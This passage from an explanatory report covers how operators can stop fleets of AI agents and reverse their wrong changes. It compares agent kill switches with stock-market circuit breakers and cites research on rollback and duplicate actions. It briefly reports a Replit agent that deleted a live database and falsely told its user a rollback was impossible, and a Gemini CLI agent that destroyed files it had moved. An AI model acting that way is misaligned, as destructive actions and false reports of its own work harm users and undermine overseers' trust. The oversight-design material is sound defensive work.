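Many tasks consist of several changes, so a sudden stop can leave a task half-finished. For example, if an agent is stopped after it pays a refund but before it marks the order as refunded, another agent or an employee could pay the refund again.

Suppose each task in the example fleet takes five changes, one a minute. At any moment, about 160 of the 200 instances are in the middle of a task. Stopping at once leaves those 160 tasks half-finished. Letting each instance complete its task takes up to four minutes and adds about 400 changes. If 1% of changes are wrong, about four of those will be mistakes, which may be acceptable for the sake of tidy records, but all 400 will be wrong if a shared mistake affects every change.

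The operator can therefore provide one stop that lets instances finish their tasks, for maintenance and mild alarms, and another that takes effect immediately. Before an immediate stop, each instance needs to have recorded its plan and completed steps so that staff can find the half-finished tasks. A useful middle option is to copy the E-mini pause, during which traders could still enter and cancel orders but no trades could take place. Paused agents could likewise read data, prepare drafts and cancel their own waiting actions while their tools block any new change.

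Stopping the agents may not stop work they have already handed to other programs. If 500 emails are waiting in a mail server's queue, the server will send them even if every agent has stopped. The pause has to cover such queues too.

A stop command can also fail to reach an instance, just as Knight's new code failed to reach the eighth server. If the command misses 1% of the example fleet, two instances keep making 120 changes an hour. D doesn't end until those two stop, even if a control screen shows the fleet as paused.

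One remedy is to require each instance to renew its permission to act every minute. The tools refuse changes from any instance whose permission has expired. To stop the fleet, the operator stops granting renewals, and even an instance that has lost contact loses its access within a minute. However, a failure of the renewal service also stops the whole fleet, so this design suits payments and deletions better than work where an interruption is dangerous.

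The operator should confirm the stop from records kept by the tools and outside services. An instance that missed the command won't report the failure, but its changes will still appear in the database. A practice stop every few months also lets the operator measure this part of D.

### What later market pauses showed

Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced pauses for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved by 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Schapiro soon acknowledged that a single odd trade could trigger the pause when nothing was wrong with the stock. She suggested blocking only trades outside a permitted price range instead.

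American exchanges began using such price bands in 2013. They reject trades outside a range around the recent average price, and pause trading in the stock for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds. An operator can copy this two-step design. A tool could refuse a refund of £5,000 when refunds are normally below £200. The fleet would pause only if agents kept attempting such refunds.

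The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. They caused 1,278 halts in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. With so many halts, they often couldn't tell what a fund was worth or trade everything they needed, and some funds sold far below the value of their holdings.

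Pausing instances separately is therefore a poor response to a problem they share. If each of the 200 instances pauses independently and an employee needs five minutes to examine each one, releasing them all takes almost 17 hours. Once several instances have paused within a few minutes, it makes more sense to pause the whole fleet and then look for what those instances have in common.

China introduced a rule for halting trading across its whole stock market in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

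A likely reason is that the two limits were too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day, so they had good reason to sell immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect. The American market-wide pause has limits of 7%, 13% and 20%. In March 2020 the market hit the first limit on four days but never reached the second. The two countries' markets differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the spacing made the difference.

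The magnet effect may not carry over directly to agents, because they have no savings to rescue before a halt. It could still appear if an agent can see how much of its daily allowance is left and its instructions stress finishing as many tasks as possible. The other problem in China applies to any fleet of agents. If the second limit is close to the first, it may trip before anyone has used the first pause to find out what is wrong.

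### How far the comparison with agents goes

Markets are easier to pause than most fleets of agents. When something goes wrong in a market, the price moves within seconds and everyone can see it, but no such number changes when agents start sending parcels to the wrong addresses. An exchange can also stop every trader on it at once, whereas agents may act through the systems of dozens of companies, none of which can stop them everywhere. Exchanges can cancel trades under rules that all members have accepted, but nobody has that power over an email or a published post.

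Fleets do have the advantage of acting more slowly than Knight's trading program. The example fleet makes about three changes a second, so it would need two weeks to make as many changes as Knight's program made trades in 45 minutes. A person who notices a problem therefore usually has time to press the stop button. Knight lost time diagnosing its problem, but with a fleet the delay is more likely to come before anyone detects the mistake.

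In 2025, the Bank of England warned that firms using AI could make the same decisions at the same time and all sell together under stress, as PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports. Breeden (2026) repeated the concern in *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' conference, about AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers. Trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but Breeden thought this could change quickly.

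Breeden asked whether markets will need new circuit breakers or kill switches that limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. She also said that having a person approve every action is probably unrealistic. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, called for better information on where firms use AI and on the risks of synchronised trading strategies in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*.

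The experimental evidence on whether AI agents will act alike is mixed. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank research bulletin, describes an experiment in which several independent agents decided whether to sell their shares in an investment fund. Agents that learned by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to runs, in which investors rush to sell because others are selling. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour varied and was hard to predict. The game was simplified, so it doesn't show how often either problem would arise in a real market. But it suggests that regulators can't set one limit for all AI traders, because some may reach it together within moments, while others behave too irregularly to provide a reliable baseline.

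## Reversing thousands of changes

Stopping a fleet of agents leaves its wrong changes in place, and more of them become impossible to undo while staff work out what to repair. Staff can often gain time by delaying whatever would make the changes irreversible. If agents have saved wrong addresses, for example, the warehouse can hold parcels for the afternoon. Staff should also suspend the automatic deletion of old backups, because the newer ones may already contain the errors.

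The repair takes five steps, and each depends on information that the operator arranged to record before anything went wrong.

| Step | What staff do | What they need from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Find | List every change the fault could have affected | Time, instance and task; version of the instructions, model and data |
| Separate | Tell wrong changes from right ones | The value before and after, and the input the agent worked from |
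| Order | Rank the repairs by deadline and dependency | Who or what has used the changed record, and what will happen to it next |
| Reverse | Restore the old state or compensate for the change | The full earlier state; for outside actions, the other company's reference number |
| Verify | Check the result and any later work | An independent record of the right value, and a history of later edits |

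A log entry such as "updated customer 4417" is of little use for reversing the change, because the update overwrote the customer's old address and the log doesn't contain it.

### Finding the wrong changes

Suppose the example fleet starts using a faulty instruction at 09:00, and the last instance stops at 12:00. By then the fleet has made 36,000 changes, of which 360 are wrong. Reading all 36,000 at one a minute would take 600 hours. The best way to narrow the search is usually to describe the fault precisely. If the instances made mistakes only in addresses with a flat number, searching the log for those addresses might leave 2,000 changes to check.

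An automatic comparison of each new address with the customer's message can shorten the list further, but staff shouldn't reverse every change it flags. If it flags all 360 wrong changes and 1% of the 35,640 correct ones, reversing all 716 would fix 360 addresses and break 356.

The search also has to cover what other programs and agents did with the wrong values. *Always-On Agents* proposes linking every action to the records that led to it. Staff who discover a bad record could then list the payments, messages and other decisions that relied on it. The survey notes that widely used tests of agents don't check whether an agent leaves such links.

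### Working through the repair queue

At 12:00, all 360 wrong changes are still inside their four-hour windows, but a team that repairs 60 an hour can repair at most 240 before the last window closes at 16:00. Comparing only D with W would wrongly suggest that staff can save all 360, because it leaves out repair time. How close the team gets to 240 depends on the order in which it works.

| Order of repairs | Changes saved | Changes that become permanent |
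|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, including expired ones | 120 | 240 |
| Newest first | 160 | 200 |
| Oldest first, skipping expired ones | 240 | 120 |

A team that works strictly from the oldest change to the newest can repair the 120 changes made before 10:00 in time, finishing at 14:00. Every later repair comes too late, because windows are closing at 120 an hour, twice as fast as the team works. If the team skips the expired changes, it can save another 120 by 16:00.

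The team can also choose which changes to leave unreversed. If it skips one in every three from the start, it has enough time to reverse all the others. It can therefore take the changes three at a time and skip the one that would do the least harm if left in place, such as a misdirected catalogue rather than misdirected medicine.

To save all 360, the team would have to repair 90 an hour. The stricter test D + R < W would require 360 an hour. The lower rate allows for the later deadlines but leaves no margin. It also assumes the team knows at noon which changes are wrong. If the search takes until 13:00, the team needs to repair 120 an hour to save everything, and at 60 an hour it saves only 180.

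Dependencies between actions can matter more than deadlines in deciding what to undo first. Suppose one agent creates an order by mistake and another issues an invoice for it. If the accounting system doesn't allow staff to cancel an order with an open invoice, they have to cancel the invoice first, even if its cancellation deadline is later. When actions build on each other, staff generally have to undo them in reverse order. If a wrong value has been copied, staff should correct the source before the copies, or the next automatic update may put the wrong value back.

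### Restoring a snapshot or repairing changes one by one

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. Restoring the database from a 09:00 snapshot would remove all 360 wrong changes at once, without anyone having to identify them. It would also discard the 35,640 correct changes, along with everything employees and customers did in the database that morning. The fleet could redo its work in another three hours, but customers wouldn't know to place their orders again. The restored database may also no longer show which emails the fleet has sent.

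A full restoration makes more sense when almost every change is wrong and nobody else has used the database. In other cases, staff can load the snapshot as a separate database and copy back only the old values of the affected records.

Even a narrow repair can erase later work. In the text-file tests described earlier, Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways to undo an agent's edit: restoring the saved copy, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and removing only the agent's edit with a three-way merge of the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. They tested each method on four files in four situations, for a total of 48 observations.

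| Situation | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file as it was | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| Later edit on the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file as it was | Left the file as it was |
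| No saved copy available | Blocked the agent's edit in advance | Blocked the agent's edit in advance | Blocked the agent's edit in advance |

The result was the same for all four files in every situation. But the files differed only in their characters and line endings, and no two edits happened at the same moment, so the 48 observations are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a repair needs checks both that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived. If staff checked only whether a file matched its original state, the method that erased other people's edits would pass every time.

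### Undo commands that remove the wrong thing

Waghmare and Sufi also tested undo commands in Git, which keeps a history of changes to files, and in SQLite, a small database program. Git's documented undo command worked after an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the same command restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

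The command also removes the latest commit, no matter who made it. When another contributor had committed after the agent, the command removed that contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A check prevented this by blocking the command unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

In SQLite, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had later added to it. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss.

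A conditional update avoids this problem by changing a value back only if the record still contains what the agent wrote. For a wrong address, the instruction might be "replace 12 Mill Lane with 7 Park Road only if the address is still 12 Mill Lane". If the customer has already corrected the address, the condition fails and the correction stays. In the SQLite tests, conditional updates restored the old value when someone had changed a different row, and did nothing when someone had changed the same row. With this method, a program could process the fleet's 360 wrong changes and give staff a list of the records it skipped.

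### Compensation in practice

When nobody can restore the earlier state, staff have to compensate for the change. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way to do this, which they called a saga. It divides a long task into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and the trip is called off, the agent cancels the car, then the hotel, then the flight.

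A compensating action can cost money, and it can fail. The hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and a refund sent to a closed account may be returned. Staff therefore have to record whether each compensation succeeded. They should also check what the customer has already done, because someone whom an agent charged twice may have recovered the money through the bank, and another refund would overpay them. Customers with similar losses should get similar remedies. After the flash crash, some investors with similar losses were treated differently because their trades fell on different sides of the exchanges' threshold for cancellation.

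*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates compensation for agents that use a database. Its software sits between the agent and the database, saves the old values before each change, and records afterwards which rows changed. To go back, it reverses the database changes, latest first, and restores the agent's files and running programs from a local snapshot. It rejects any request it can't make reversible.

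In a test on 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the completion time, so the delay is a weak argument against keeping such records. The test did not measure how often the recovery left everything correct. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. That is unlikely in a fleet whose 200 instances share a database, where reversing one instance's change could overwrite another's. A fleet would have to combine the saved values with conditional updates.

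### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Many agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop, can return an agent to an earlier checkpoint after a crash. This restores the agent's own state, including its memory of the task, but doesn't reverse what it has done elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes during the next step. The framework returns it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent doesn't remember paying and sends the $500 again.

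Conventional software guards against this by giving each request a unique reference and reusing it when it tries again, so the bank can recognise the repeat and ignore it. A language model rewrites the request and may generate a different reference. If the reference differs, the bank treats the request as another payment. In an experiment with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs that were restored and in none of the 10 that were not. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

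Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also revive a permission it has already used. Suppose a manager approves deleting one customer's data. If someone later returns the agent to the moment just after the approval, it could use that approval to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, reusing the approval worked both times when the server checked only whether it was genuine, but failed when the server also kept a list of used approvals.

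Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that stays unchanged when an agent is restored. When the restored agent attempts an action, a separate language model compares it with the log. If the purpose is the same, the agent receives the earlier response instead of repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail differs, the software blocks the action until someone explicitly approves a new course. Zheng and colleagues have not yet built or tested this system. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes another system, Crab, that also gives restored agents saved responses to avoid repeating actions.

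A simpler safeguard is to have ordinary software create the reference from the task, such as "refund for order 5512", so that the model can't change it. This works only if the receiving service checks for repeats. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 tasks in which an action succeeded but the agent never received the confirmation. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53% of trials. With references added, there were no duplicates on the three tasks whose service checked them, but the overall rate fell only to 45% because the other nine tasks used services that didn't.

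The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. The main test used two small models, but Sah and colleagues found the same gap with larger commercial ones. If a service doesn't check references, someone should find out whether the first action went through before repeating it.

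### Recovery systems for agents

Recovery works better when the operator controls everything the agent has changed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's files and its memory of the task together at each step. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier point, restore both, and keep a note about what went wrong.

Rewinding both the agent's memory and its files raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. In a separate test with 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30%, compared with 8% for continuing from the same point. Restoring the agent's memory but not its files resulted in a success rate of only 43.9% on the 82 tasks, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. A partial restoration can be worse than none because the agent's memory no longer matches its files.

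One task shows why it matters how far back the agent goes. A wrong setting overwrote six test files that the agent was supposed to preserve. When the agent carried on, it made replacements that behaved like the originals but had different contents. Starting over recovered the files but lost the repairs the agent had already finished, and none of 26 attempts met all the requirements. Rewinding to just before the mistake preserved both the files and the repairs, and the agent completed the task.

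Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, turn this into a rule. Their system goes back to the latest point where the cause of the failure is absent. It also removes claims that are no longer true after the restoration, such as that the agent has already collected an item, but keeps general lessons. The system raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points.

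AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace and can't undo requests to outside services. Restoring an agent also doesn't help if it then follows the same bad plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model reviewed 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. It attributed 56 to faults in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, which a restored agent would have repeated. These counts are rough because people didn't systematically check the model's judgements.

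Few researchers have worked on recovery. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 include some form of rollback. Some of those 27 only correct an agent's memory, and others compensate for a half-finished task. Even fewer can reverse outside effects such as payments, but the survey doesn't give a separate count of them. It covers research papers, so it doesn't show how many commercial products can do this.

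### Letting agents do the repair

Agents can reverse changes as quickly as they made them. If each of the 200 instances reverses one change a minute, they can undo all 360 in about two minutes. The team in the earlier example works for four hours and still loses a third of them.

The agents doing the repair may repeat the original fault. Instances that misread addresses with a flat number will probably misread them again during the repair. An agent may also be wrong about what it has done. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, tried to create a folder and didn't notice that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one by one into the folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse this, it looked for the files in the same missing folder.

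In another case, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database and wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data. Vanlightly doubts that an agent that has just made such mistakes should attempt repairs, and recommends recovery systems that don't depend on the agent.

The failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* support this caution. In 34 of them, a response followed the mistake, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the faulty state, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

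People can make a failure worse too, as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed working code from seven servers. So it makes sense to separate proposing a repair from carrying it out. Agents can search the logs and list the old value, the wrong value and the evidence for each record. Someone then checks the list against an independent source, and an ordinary program makes the conditional updates. Unlike an agent, the program can't try something else when an update fails.

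Staff should try the program on about 30 records before running it on all 360. These should include difficult cases, such as an address that the customer has since changed or one that another program has copied. Staff should first save the current state of each record, even though it is wrong, so that they can undo a bad repair. Afterwards they should check the results against the customers' messages rather than the agents' report.

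If the repair would damage 10% of records, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it would damage 1%, the chance is only 26%. The trial will therefore usually catch a mistake that affects many records but, like a staged rollout, can miss rare faults. Staff can limit the damage from rare faults by repairing 100 records next and checking a sample before continuing with the rest.

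Checking 30 records at one a minute takes half an hour. In the example, the first window closes an hour after the fleet stops, so staff have time for the trial if they find the wrong changes quickly. If they don't, some staff can repair the oldest changes by hand while the others run the trial.
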